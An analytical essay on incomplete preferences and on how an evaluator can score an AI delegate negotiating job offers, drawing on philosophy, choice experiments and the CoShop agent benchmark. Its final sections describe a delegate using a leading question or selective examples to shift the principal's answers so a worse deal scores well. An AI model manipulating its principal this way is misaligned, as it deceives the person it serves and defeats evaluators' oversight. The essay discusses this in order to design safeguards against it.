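Elson argues in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the principle leads to a contradiction if anything is a borderline case of anything, and that it applies to nothing if there are no borderline cases. Broome himself says that neither of the two arguments in his chapter is conclusive.

### A fourth way to compare

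Broome's main opponents take the principal's reports at face value. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, traces the standard account of incomparability to Joseph Raz. On that account, the claims that A is better than B, that A is worse than B and that the two are equally good are all false, and none of them is vague. The small-improvement argument directly supports this account if we accept transitivity and the principal's three reports.

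Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds, but denies that the options are incomparable. She says they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. She argues that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. A job that pays 80,000 with one day at home is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. Raising its salary a little at a time to 100,000 turns it into A. If no single small raise can destroy comparability, A and B must be comparable too.

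*Parity and Comparability* objects that this premise begs the question, since accepting it leaves very little room for incomparability. The principal's weights show where a believer in incomparability would disagree with it. At a salary of 97,900, the job loses to B at every weight from 4 to 7, but at 98,100 it beats B at the lowest of those weights, so a raise of 200 turns a settled comparison into an open one. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang answers that she claims the premise only for certain cases, and that a small change can sometimes have large effects, for instance by making a new consideration matter.

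In the same chapter, Chang agrees that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she gives two further reasons to reject Broome's view. One is that we can resolve vagueness by decree. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, which settles the matter. But someone torn between investment banking and interior design can't settle the question by stipulating that banking is the better career. Likewise, the principal's question would remain open if her employer's paperwork defined the "better" offer as the one with the higher salary. This argument is persuasive against the idea that the difficulty is entirely about what a word means. Chang thinks it also works if the vagueness is in the world itself, although it is less obvious why a decree should settle anything in that case.

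Chang's other reason concerns a series of choices. Suppose the principal swaps A⁺ for B and then B for A, which leaves her with 1,000 less than she started with and nothing in return. At least one of the swaps is a loss at every possible weight, so Chang thinks the series would be impermissible if the case were one of vagueness. She thinks it is permissible in a hard case, and suggests that part of the point of hard cases is to let rational people change direction even at a loss. A sceptic can say that the principal has plainly blundered, and that it is a flaw in a theory to permit the series.

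An evaluator needs a set of permissible functions to represent either parity or Raz's incomparability. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's model of parity, two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. The weights from 4 to 7 fit this definition exactly, since some favour A and others favour B. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the set alone whether the two deals are on a par or incomparable.

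### When only experience could answer

So far the principal has known what she was comparing, but she may never have worked from home three days a week. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a college graduate who is considering medical school and can't say precisely how attractive she would find life as a physician. Thinking harder may not help her. Weirich writes, "Reflection cannot make up for a lack of experience." His theory is about idealized agents who know their own minds and reflect effortlessly and instantly, and even they may have no precise utility for something they haven't experienced.

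Weirich treats such a person's attitude as definite, even though no single number can represent it. An interval may represent it accurately. Weirich doesn't conclude that the person has a hidden number.

This case falls between Sen's two categories. The principal may be right that she has no ranking of A and B now and that she will have one after a few months at home. On the day the delegate signs, the gap is indeterminate, because no question would produce a preference. The evaluator should use the permissible weights she has that day, 4 to 7, even if a narrower set would describe her by the summer.

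A colleague who has spent years working both in the office and at home may still be torn. The evaluator might write down the same interval for this colleague as for the newcomer, yet a delegate could reasonably treat them differently. For the newcomer, it would be worth asking the employer for a three-month trial, or for a clause that lets her revise the number of days. Such terms would let her postpone a choice she expects to be able to make later, which Arlegi and colleagues find valuable. The colleague has much less reason to want them.

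Three months at home might change what the newcomer wants, by getting her used to quiet mornings or making her miss company, rather than reveal a weight she had all along. If she then values a day at 6.5, that may not have been her weight when the delegate signed, so an evaluator shouldn't use the later figure to fault the earlier deal.

### What an evaluator can decide anyway

Whichever view is right, signing C is a mistake when B is available, and the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the principal can compare C with A. Arlegi and colleagues give the example of a vegetarian who has no preference between chicken and turkey. She loses nothing by leaving the two unranked as long as the menu includes a vegetarian meal. When scoring a delegate, the evaluator only needs to consider gaps in the principal's preferences between undominated deals.

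The evaluator also has good reason not to record "neither" as a tie. A tie between A and B would put the principal's weight at exactly 5, and at that weight another 1,000 of salary would make her choose A⁺ over B, but she has said that it wouldn't. An epistemicist may think she is mistaken, but has no more reason to pick 5 than any other weight in the range.

Even someone who gives up transitivity will usually reach the same verdicts. Suppose A, A⁺ and B are all on offer. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) cites Sen's result that a best option, meaning one at least as good as every other, exists whenever preferences are complete and do not run in a circle. If the principal is indifferent between B and each of the other two but prefers A⁺ to A, then A⁺ and B are both best and A is not. If her preferences are incomplete instead, A⁺ and B are undominated and A is dominated. On the epistemicist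 view, one of A⁺ and B must be best, and A can't be. So the delegate that signs A has made a mistake on each of these accounts.

The dispute affects the score when A⁺ is unavailable and the delegate must choose between A and B. If she has one hidden weight, equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 7, A is worth on average 1,000 less to her than B. If the whole range is permissible, neither choice is a mistake.

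## Telling the two kinds of gap apart

An evaluator has only the principal's answers and choices to determine which kind of gap lies between A and B. Economists have the same problem with their experimental subjects, and they have tried several ways to detect when someone has no preference. Most of these methods can show that a person lacks a clear preference when asked, but few can show whether she would have found one with more time.

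### What a forced choice hides

The usual experiment shows a person two options and makes her pick one. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that her choices reveal her preferences directly if we assume those preferences are complete. Without that assumption, we learn much less from a choice. Suppose the principal has to choose and takes A. The record would look the same in three different cases. Her weight may be 4, so that she prefers A. It may be exactly 5, in which case she is indifferent and had to take something. Or every weight from 4 to 7 may be permissible, and she took A because it was at the top of the page.

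Forcing people to choose may also make their choices less consistent. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, showed people 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now" and pay a small fee if that menu counted. Of the people who had to choose, 57% never contradicted an earlier choice, compared with 71% of those who could wait. Part of the difference arises because people who skip menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of people who would have avoided contradictions by choosing at random, the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4.

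### Saying "I don't know"

The simplest remedy is to let people say that they cannot rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, recruited 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. For each pair, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

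Rewarding an honest "I don't know" is hard because the subject has to receive one gamble or the other. Nielsen and Rigotti avoided this by telling the subject that they would use her answers to work out what kinds of gamble she liked, pick two gambles she had not chosen between, and pay her the one they thought she preferred. They would ignore any question she had answered with "I don't know". She was in much the same position as a principal with a delegate, since her answers would guide a choice that someone else made for her.

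About 39% of the subjects used the answer at least once, but it made up only about 3% of all answers. Those who used it did so on an average of 3.3 of the 50 questions, and nobody used it more than 17 times.

When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know, so most people could tell being indifferent from not knowing their preference. Another of their checks is less convincing. If someone can't rank two gambles, she shouldn't prefer the second to an improved version of the first. When subjects stated a strict preference in such cases, 87% of those preferences favored the improved gamble. But the figure was 89% for gambles they had called equal, so this check can't separate indecision from indifference. The gambles they couldn't rank did differ more in their payoffs than the ones they called equal, which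 suggests that subjects faced hard trade-offs and not just near-ties.

The most important result for an evaluator is that people say "I don't know" both when they lack a fact and when they have the facts but no preference. In a side treatment with 200 new people, Nielsen and Rigotti replaced some of the payoffs with symbols for unknown amounts, and put some of the symbols into awkward sums. 76% of people said "I don't know" at least once, and 51% said it in one particular comparison. With the researchers' assigned amounts filled in, that comparison was between a gamble paying $5 or $4 and a gamble paying $5 or $3, which anyone who saw the numbers could have answered.

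Subjects in the main experiment may have said "I don't know" because they didn't know how likely a verb was. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore repeated the experiment with about 300 people who knew that the chance was a third or a half, and 37% of them still said "I don't know" at least once. This makes the missing probability an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that subjects had thought the comparisons through. In the main experiment, they spent an average of about ten seconds on a comparison before saying that they didn't know.

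A definite answer also does not prove that the person has a preference. Some of the 61% who never said "I don't know" may have used a rule of thumb to get through the questions. The principal could do the same by always taking the higher salary.

### Changing the answer

Subjects also made the same comparisons without being able to report a tie or answer "I don't know". In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti treat such reversals as a possible sign that people have incomplete preferences without noticing it. By that measure, 95% of subjects had incomplete preferences, or 98% including those who said so directly.

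Occasional inattention could produce a figure that high. Suppose a subject has complete preferences, has stated 45 of them, and has a 5% chance of reversing each one through inattention. The probability that she reverses at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Slips on that scale are plausible, since even when one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, subjects said they preferred it only 89% of the time.

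The pattern of the reversals is better evidence than their number. Reversals were most common in the comparisons where other subjects had said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles. Some comparisons were evidently harder than others, but a comparison can be hard because a person has no preference or because her preference is slight. Nielsen and Rigotti also accept that they can't rule out choices with a random element. A subject who closed the gap by working out what she wanted halfway through the session would also have reversed her answer.

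### Choosing several options

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each worth £20. At the end, one menu counted for each person. Anyone who had chosen everything on it received one of the options at random. Anyone who had chosen only some could now pick one, and lost money only if she picked something she had left out.

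On menus with two options, people chose both 16% of the time, and 71% of people chose every option on at least one menu. Gerasimou interprets this as indifference. For 100 subjects, each person's choices came reasonably close to a single ranking with ties allowed, and for 83% of those subjects the best-fitting ranking had at least one tie.

This interpretation assumes that the subjects had complete preferences. An indifferent subject has no reason to mind a random pick between A and B, but a subject who can't rank them might also choose both, and the analysis would then wrongly record her as indifferent. When the menu had three options, a subject could also choose two of them to put off deciding between those two until the end. She lost nothing by waiting, even if a minute's thought would have settled the choice.

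To separate a tie from indecision, the experimenter could make one option slightly better, as in the small-improvement argument.

### Staying undecided after a small improvement

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, ran a test of this kind with two urns of red and black balls. Nobody in the room knew the mix in one urn. The mix in the other was known, and it went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over each subject's 21 decisions. A subject won €15 if a ball of her colour was drawn from the urn she had chosen. She could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then choose for her.

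A subject who puts a definite value on the unknown urn can be indifferent at only one step, because five more balls of her colour make the known urn better. But 48% of the 35 subjects in the analysis ticked the middle option at least twice, most of them at neighbouring steps, so they can't all have been indifferent each time, despite the option's label. Cettolin and Riedl excluded another 20 people who made plainly bad choices at one end of the list, though they report similar results with everyone included.

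They also checked whether carelessness could explain the pattern. In a second experiment, they replaced the unknown urn with €7.50 for certain, and only 10% of subjects ticked the middle option more than once. Careless subjects should have done so as often as in the first experiment. In a third experiment, the unknown urn paid €20. The middle option became more popular at steps where the known urn had a better chance of winning, as we would expect if subjects had a range of probabilities in mind for the unknown urn.

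So a person who stays undecided after a small improvement probably isn't indifferent, but her gap may still be easy to close. Any of these subjects could have ranked the two €15 urns if allowed to count the balls. The principal already knows the salary and the days in both deals, and has nothing comparable to count.

### Paying for a random choice

People may also choose a random device because they like to randomize. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), a later version of the study, therefore tested whether people would pay for the device. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, about half of those who had repeatedly chosen it always refused to pay a small amount for it, and about a third always paid. Cettolin and Riedl took the refusals as consistent with incomplete preferences and the payments as consistent with a taste for randomizing.

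Paying to randomize may therefore be evidence against indecision. If the principal can't rank A and B, she has no obvious reason to give up salary for a coin toss between them. But she might pay a little to avoid blame for a bad choice, as might a laboratory subject. Nielsen and Rigotti list other possible motives, such as enjoyment of gambling and mistaken beliefs about where the uncertainty comes from.

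### Paying to decide later

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice at a small cost. Subjects could commit immediately to either a gamble with slightly raised prizes or a slightly raised sum of money, or they could wait a week and choose between the original gamble and the original sum. According to Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, most subjects chose to wait. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

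The raised prizes serve as a small improvement, so someone who was merely indifferent between the original gamble and sum wouldn't wait. But Cettolin and Riedl object that the conclusion depends on a link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. A person can have a clear preference today and still keep both options open because she expects to want something different next week.

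In the headset experiments, 35% of the 154 people who could postpone a choice did so at least once, and those who did postponed at nearly half of their menus. In the first experiment, postponing cost £1 and subjects could try on the headsets before their final choice, so some may simply have been paying for information. In the second, subjects learned nothing new after postponing, and the share who postponed was not significantly different. But the fee was also lower, at 50p, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information.

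In the first experiment, 58 people postponed the choice on at least one menu with only one headset, although they had nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the analysis, which kept 86 people from the same treatment. Many subjects must have misunderstood the fee or paid it for reasons unrelated to comparing headsets, and the same may be true of some postponements on longer menus.

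Even a well-understood fee has a drawback for the evaluator, because paying to postpone is a better sign of a gap the principal expects to close than of an indeterminate one. As in the model of Arlegi and colleagues, waiting is valuable only to a principal who expects to know her mind in time.

### Measuring the width of a gap

Karni and Vierø have a way to measure how incomplete someone's preferences are. Take a gamble *p* and ask which certain sums she would rank above it and which below. Let *c*₁ be the point up to which she prefers the gamble, and *c*₂ the point above which she prefers the money. Their measure of incomplete taste at *p* is

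*c*₂ − *c*₁,

which is zero if she can rank the gamble against every sum. They define a similar measure for beliefs, using the range of winning chances at which she can't rank a known lottery against a bet on an uncertain event.

We can apply the same idea to the principal by keeping B fixed and varying the salary of a job with one day at home. With weights from 4 to 7, the comparison stays open at salaries from 98,000 to 104,000, so her gap is 6,000 wide. The jobs differ by two days at home, so the gap is 3,000 per day, which is the difference between the lowest and highest weights.

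Karni and Vierø also propose a way to make honest answers worthwhile. In the job version, the principal names two salaries, and then a salary is drawn at random. If it is no higher than her lower figure, she gets B. If it is at least as high as her upper figure, she gets the one-day job at the drawn salary. If it falls in between, she chooses later, with a small fee deducted from whichever deal she picks. If her range is too wide, she risks paying the fee for a choice she could already have made, and if it is too narrow, she may commit herself too early. For gambles and sums of money, Karni and Vierø prove that honest reporting is the only dominant strategy when the fee is small enough.

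The proof assumes that she receives a signal before the later choice, which may be new information or a "subconscious impulse". If she expects no such signal, she has no reason to pay the fee, however open the comparison is. Karni and Vierø also show that someone who fills her gaps with a fixed rule, such as judging each option by its worst case, would name a single figure. So her ranking may be incomplete even when the width is zero, and a positive width may come from a gap that later closes.

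Nielsen and Rigotti wrote in 2022 that they knew of no behavioural test of the related schemes for ranges of probabilities. Other researchers have tried to measure the range. Qiu's *Indecisiveness* (2019) models people who try to complete their incomplete preferences, and reports an experiment that supports the model. Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered a trial, *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, in which subjects can defer some of the choices in a list, so that the deferred rows mark the range in which they are unsure.

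### Where the measures disagree

| Sign | Experiment | People who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" at least once | Nielsen and Rigotti | 39% |
| Reversed a strict preference at least once | Nielsen and Rigotti | 95% |
| Chose everything on a menu at least once | Gerasimou | 71% |
| Used the random device at least twice, unknown urn | Cettolin and Riedl | 48% |
| Used the random device at least twice, certain sum | Cettolin and Riedl | 10% |
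| Paid to postpone at least once | Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 35% |

These percentages estimate different quantities. The experiments used different goods and different numbers of questions, and a longer questionnaire gives people more chances to show a sign at least once. The consequences of the answer probably matter too. Nielsen and Rigotti report that only about 10% of people displayed indecision in two early experiments by Cohen and colleagues, in which the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know". In a later experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, 87% said they were unsure about at least one choice, but they still had to say where they would switch from one option to the other.

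The experiments also point to different sources for the gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti found that giving people exact probabilities hardly changed how many said "I don't know", and concluded that the main cause was unsettled taste, in this case how much risk a person wants to take. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a certain sum, so that subjects knew every probability, repeated use of the random device fell from 48% to 10%, which suggests unsettled beliefs. Part of the difference may come from the counting, since Nielsen and Rigotti included people who said "I don't know" only once, while the Cettolin and Riedl figures cover repeated use. It may also be easier to compare a gamble with a certain sum than with another gamble. When a principal is choosing a job, an evaluator can't assume either source, and should ask her whether she is missing a fact or can't weigh the facts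 she has.

### Whether anyone asked again

To tell an unelicited gap from an indeterminate one, a researcher would have to ask the person to make the same comparison again after thinking about it, with "I don't know" still available. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's subjects had a week to think, and those in the headset experiments had until the end of the session, but both groups then had to choose, which people can do without having formed a preference.

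Nielsen and Rigotti asked one question twice with all four answers available, because both blocks of questions asked people to choose between the two gambles used as fixed points of comparison. They used the repetition to test transitivity and did not report how many people were undecided both times, though that count would have covered only a few minutes' thought.

The closest evidence comes from Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who tested whether people learned their preferences as they worked through the menus. The same five headsets kept coming up, so people who were gradually making up their minds should have postponed less and less. Postponement showed no detectable change over the sequence of menus. But among people who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. Having to choose may have helped them discover what they wanted, or they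 may have consistently followed a simple rule, which would have had the same effect.

So we don't know how many of the gaps in these experiments would have survived a second round of questions.

### A questioning protocol

An evaluator can run that second round with the principal. The protocol below combines the more useful signs and leaves out payment for a random choice, which is too hard to interpret.

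1. **Ask with four answers available.** Show her A and B with all the facts, and let her say that she prefers A, prefers B, finds them equally good or can't say. Tell her that the delegate will act on her definite answers and ignore the others. Include B against itself and B against C as checks. If she fails them, she has probably not read the questions.
2. **Ask why she can't say.** If she needs a fact, such as the price of a season ticket, find it and repeat the question. If she hasn't thought about it yet, give her time.
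3. **Vary the salary.** Raise and lower the salary in A, in no particular order, until she has a firm preference in each direction. If she called the deals equally good but a raise of 1,000 doesn't decide it, treat her answer as "can't say".
4. **Ask again a week later.** Change the order of the questions, don't show her the old answers, and keep "can't say" available. Also ask whether she would give up a little salary to decide later still, and what she expects to know by then.
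5. **Sort the comparisons.** If she gives the same firm answer both times, the gap was unelicited. If the range of salaries hasn't moved, no fact is missing and she expects to learn nothing more, treat the gap as indeterminate for now. Leave everything else unclassified, including any comparison on which she has changed her mind.

The principal can have both kinds of gap, so the label applies to each comparison separately. Her first two remarks put the weight between 2 and 10, and patient questioning narrowed it to between 4 and 7. She could say whether she would give up 3,000 for another day at home as soon as someone asked, so that gap was unelicited. If the narrower range remains a week later, the gap over whether she would give up 5,000 is indeterminate.

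The protocol can wrongly call a gap indeterminate when more thought or experience would have closed it. She may answer "can't say" because she is tired of the questions, needs to try the arrangement first, or finds it the quickest answer. If more thought would have shown that her weight was 7, the evaluator would excuse a delegate for signing A even though B was worth 4,000 more to her.

Asking twice can also mistake an invented answer for a preference. A principal who has no preference but feels she ought to answer might pick a deal at random each time, and her two answers would then match half the time. If both were B, the evaluator would count a loss against a delegate that signs A, even though she has lost nothing. Asking a third time cuts the chance that random answers all match to a quarter, but it also discards more real preferences. If the 14% reversal rate in Nielsen and Rigotti's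 experiment came entirely from independent slips by people with real preferences, each answer would be wrong about 7.6% of the time, and a person with a real preference would give three matching answers only 79% of the time. Repetition helps less if the principal remembers her earlier answers, and it doesn't help at all if the questions created her preference.

The experiments don't show how often the opposite error occurs, which is calling a gap indeterminate too soon, because the researchers didn't follow undecided people until they made up their minds. An evaluator could estimate the rate by returning to a sample of principals after a few months and counting how many of the gaps marked indeterminate have closed. This count may overstate the error, since some gaps will have closed because the person now wants something different.

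## When the question creates the preference

Suppose the principal has never compared deals A and B. Her delegate signs A on Monday, and on Tuesday the evaluator shows her both deals and she says she prefers B. If she already had a weight of 7 on Monday, the delegate's choice cost her the equivalent of 4,000 in salary. If she formed the preference while answering, A was not a worse deal by any preference she held on Monday. She gives the same answer in both cases, so her answer does not show whether she had the preference before she was asked.

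### Built or uncovered

Many psychologists think that people form preferences like this all the time. Fischhoff (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argues that nobody can know what they want in every situation, so people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. The principal may care about her children and her savings without having a view on giving up 10,000 for two days at home. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute this to people's limited capacity to process information, and add that how people construct a preference depends on the task. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, therefore treat measuring a preference as closer to helping build it than to uncovering one that already exists.

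The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Ferreira and Gravel's *Revealing preference discovery* describes it as the idea that people behave inconsistently when a task is new to them but find stable preferences with enough practice. On this view, their early inconsistencies are mistakes about what they want. Braga and Starmer's *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005) considers the implications for surveys that guide public policy, where answers that seem to contradict standard theory might only be errors in stating a preference.

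Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence for the hypothesis mixed, although in several experiments people's choices became more rational with experience. But practice could also make choices more consistent by building a preference. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied this with 84 students and unpleasant artificial noises, picked because nobody would have any experience of them. The noises differed in loudness, length and how many points a student earned by listening. In 20 warm-up rounds, some students only read descriptions of the noises, and others also heard them. Two other groups chose between two noises in each round and heard the one they chose. One of these groups faced real trade-offs, while the other always had one plainly worse option. Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs. Preferences settled fastest among the students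 who had faced trade-offs. Two further studies found that making choices, and repeating them, also made preferences more stable.

Hoeffler and Ariely take a middle position, in which newcomers construct their preferences and experienced people have stable ones. In their study, making repeated choices stabilized students' preferences. The questioning protocol in the previous section also has the principal choose repeatedly, between pay and days at home. If her answers are the same a week later, the protocol itself may be the reason.

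A constructed answer isn't necessarily arbitrary, though. Most people have never worked out 17 × 24, but every correct method gives 408. Similarly, the principal's basic values might lead her to B however she thinks the choice through. She could then have settled the comparison if asked, so the gap was unelicited even though she had no ready answer. If she would reach A by one reasonable route and B by another, the gap was indeterminate, and the question determined which she chose. The evaluator therefore needs to find out whether a different question would have produced a different answer.

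### Choosing and matching

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published 1988) compared two ways of asking for the same preference. In a choice, a person picks one of two options. In matching, she sees the same options with one number missing and fills in the value that would make them equally good. The standard theory assumes that both methods should produce the same ranking, which is called "procedure invariance".

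In one of their problems, as Cailloux and Destercke report it, one programme would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. If someone says that a partial clean-up costing $400,000 would be as good as the full one, we can infer that she prefers the partial clean-up at $250,000. Of the 104 people who chose directly, 48% picked the full clean-up. Of the 170 who did the matching task, only 12% gave answers favouring it. Tversky and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction because they expected people to give more weight to the more important attribute, here pollution, when choosing than when matching.

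Different people did the two tasks, so the study didn't show anyone contradicting herself. But the gap is far too large to be chance. If the two groups were alike, at least 36 in every 100 people would have favoured a different programme under the other method. In a research report, Tversky calls this dependence on the method "perhaps the major empirical observation" in favour of a constructive approach. A defender of discovered preferences can reply that the problem was hypothetical and unfamiliar, and that one method may have measured people's real preferences while the other distorted them, though the two percentages aren't enough to tell which method did which.

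The same thing could happen with the job. Suppose pay is the more important term to the principal. She says that a job with three days at home would need to pay 88,000 to be as good as A. That implies a weight of 6, so B, which pays 90,000, should be better. But when she sees A and B side by side, she notices that A pays more and picks it, which implies a weight of 5 or less. She would probably pick A again a week later, so the questioning protocol should ask her both to name an equivalent salary and to choose between the jobs.

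Other kinds of question can also produce different answers. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that people favoured the option that scored better on the most important attribute more often when choosing or judging the strength of their preference than when matching options or putting a money value on each. Rating scales fell in between. Karni and Vierø's method for measuring incompleteness, in which the principal names two salaries, could therefore give a different range from a series of choices between job offers.

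### Questions, examples and explanations

A question can also fail because the person doesn't know enough to answer it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) objects that most tests of AI agents assume an expert user, who can state all her preferences if asked. It proposes a model called CoPref, in which the agent has to help the user form some of her preferences. Its example is a novice hiker buying boots, who can't say how deep she wants the tread because she doesn't know that tread depth affects where she can walk safely.

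In CoPref, the user has a target item in mind, and her preferred value for each feature is the target's value. At first she is aware of only a few of these preferences. Each of the others becomes available to her when the agent raises that feature in the right way, which depends on the feature's type. The names of the three types come from information economics.

| Type of feature | What makes the preference available | Shopping example | Possible job example |
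|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question, an example or an explanation | Price | Days at home |
| Experience | An example | A slogan on a shirt | An open-plan office |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric | The type of pension |

One suitable message is enough, and the user never forgets or revises a preference. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may need several attempts and may change their minds.

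They tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, a participant could state a preference, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or tick "I don't care". Anyone who asked for help received it and then answered again. Every participant asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both kinds. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. Every feature except gender varied in type from person to person.

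An evaluator therefore can't always treat a question asked without explanation as adequate. If a short explanation of the pension would let the principal compare two offers, her first "can't say" doesn't make the gap indeterminate.

The study can't establish that the remaining 15% and 25% are indeterminate gaps. After the help, participants could only type a preference or tick "I don't care", and some might have ticked the box because they were indifferent, were still unsure, hadn't understood the explanation or wanted to finish. Saracay and colleagues also counted "I don't care" as a settled preference before any help, but not as a newly formed preference afterwards. If all the remaining participants were indifferent, none of these gaps was indeterminate.

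The share of indeterminate gaps could also be higher than 15% or 25%. Saracay and colleagues counted any typed answer as a preference, and they do not report asking anyone again or checking whether different examples would have led to different answers. The participants were also few, mostly young and recruited by word of mouth. Above all, the questions covered one feature at a time. Someone who has learned that she likes a high neckline hasn't said how much she would pay for one, and the principal's gap between A and B is about how much to pay for a feature.

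### CoShop and its fixed target

Saracay and colleagues turned the model into a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: H&M clothes, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. Each user's target is the last item a real person bought, or rated at least four stars out of five. An agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model plays the user and is given only the preferences she has formed so far. The agent succeeds if she picks the target, so it has to find the item and teach her enough to recognize it.

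Agents built on five models did much worse when they did not receive every preference at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 94.3% to 27.6%. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a question could draw out any preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. The table shows the most successful model for each catalogue.

| Catalogue | Model | User's preferences formed by the end | Target among the five items | User picked the target |
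|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&M | GPT-5.2 | 46% | 65% | 56% |
| MovieLens | GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 48% | 46% |
| Goodreads | GPT-4.1-mini | 38% | 21% | 20% |

None of the models explained technical features unprompted, so none made any credence preferences available. They mostly asked questions, and in a fifth of its questions GPT-5.2 only asked users to confirm something they had already said. The models also showed examples, but often described them incompletely. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with full catalogue entries, the share of preferences formed rose from 44% to 61% and the model's success rate from 36% to 46%. Newer models may explain more on their own.

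These scores depend on how the benchmark assigns features to types. Saracay and colleagues inferred each user's types from past purchases, not from what the user could have answered. A book's author counts as a credence feature for all 100 Goodreads users, although most readers can say which authors they like without a technical explanation. The language model that played the user also had to identify which features each agent had mentioned, and it did so correctly for only 74% of the questions.

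The more important limitation for an evaluator is that the user's target is fixed. Suppose one agent shows a hiker narrow boots and praises their grip, while another shows her wide boots and praises their comfort. A real novice might want different boots depending on which agent she talked to. A CoPref user ends up wanting the target's width either way, because the conversation affects only which of her preferences she becomes aware of. Saracay and colleagues describe this as constructing preferences, but it is closer to Plott's idea of discovery. Every gap in the model has one right answer that some message would bring out. Because no gap is indeterminate, an evaluator can't use the model to tell whether an agent has influenced the user's answers.

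CoShop fixes the right answer before the conversation starts, and there is a good reason to do so. If the answer could change, an agent could get full marks by talking the user into wanting whatever it had found first. An evaluator who allows preferences to form during the conversation needs some other protection against persuasion.

### Scoring with answers that can change

The evaluator should record how she got each answer, including the date, the wording, who asked, and any examples or explanations the principal saw first. An answer the principal gave on Tuesday would then not automatically count against a deal the delegate made on Monday. But this seems to favour a delegate that never asks anything, because there would be no earlier answer to hold against it. To avoid this, the evaluator can interview the principal before the negotiation and withhold the answers from the delegate, but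 the interview could itself change what the principal wants. With many principals, the evaluator could interview a random half beforehand and everyone afterwards. A difference between the two halves' later answers would suggest that the first interview had an effect, though it wouldn't show which principals' preferences had changed.

When the principal's answer changes with the wording, the evaluator should treat the comparison as open. Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an intuitive attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in context. By that definition, a principal who favours B when matching and A when choosing has no preference between them. A defender of discovered preferences would object that one of her answers may be an error. If her weight really is 6, B is worth 2,000 more to her than A, and the evaluator would be excusing a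 delegate that signed A.

The evaluator could avoid open comparisons by always using the same kind of question. Cailloux and Destercke accept this for some research, but doubt that it suits software that advises people. Using only one kind of question would also make the delegate's score depend on the evaluator's choice of method. If delegates bought the partial clean-up for 100 people like those in the beach study, they would go against the preferences of about 48 people if preferences were measured by choice, and about 12 if they were measured by matching. Leaving the comparison open seems fairer until the evaluator has a reason to trust one method more.

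Enough rewording could make almost any answer flip. To limit this risk, the evaluator should count a flip only if the principal agrees that the two questions mean the same thing, and only if it happens again when the evaluator repeats them, since a single flip may be a mistake. The evaluator can then show the principal both answers. If the principal says she misread one of the questions, her answer to the other stands. If she thinks it over and settles on one of them, the evaluator should record it as a new answer with that day's date.

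A delegate may also influence the answers that the evaluator later uses to score it. Suppose an employer has offered A. To avoid negotiating longer for B, the delegate asks the principal, "You wouldn't want to lose 10,000 a year just to be at home more, would you?" She says no. If the evaluator accepts that answer, the max regret of A falls from 10 over the original range to zero, even though the deal hasn't improved.

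A delegate can influence preferences in ways that are harder to spot than a leading question. In a theoretical model of preference discovery, Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014) find that people are more likely to keep misjudging an option if they initially ranked it low or rarely see it among their choices. A delegate that showed the principal mostly office jobs could keep her from finding out how much she would like working from home, even if everything it told her was true.

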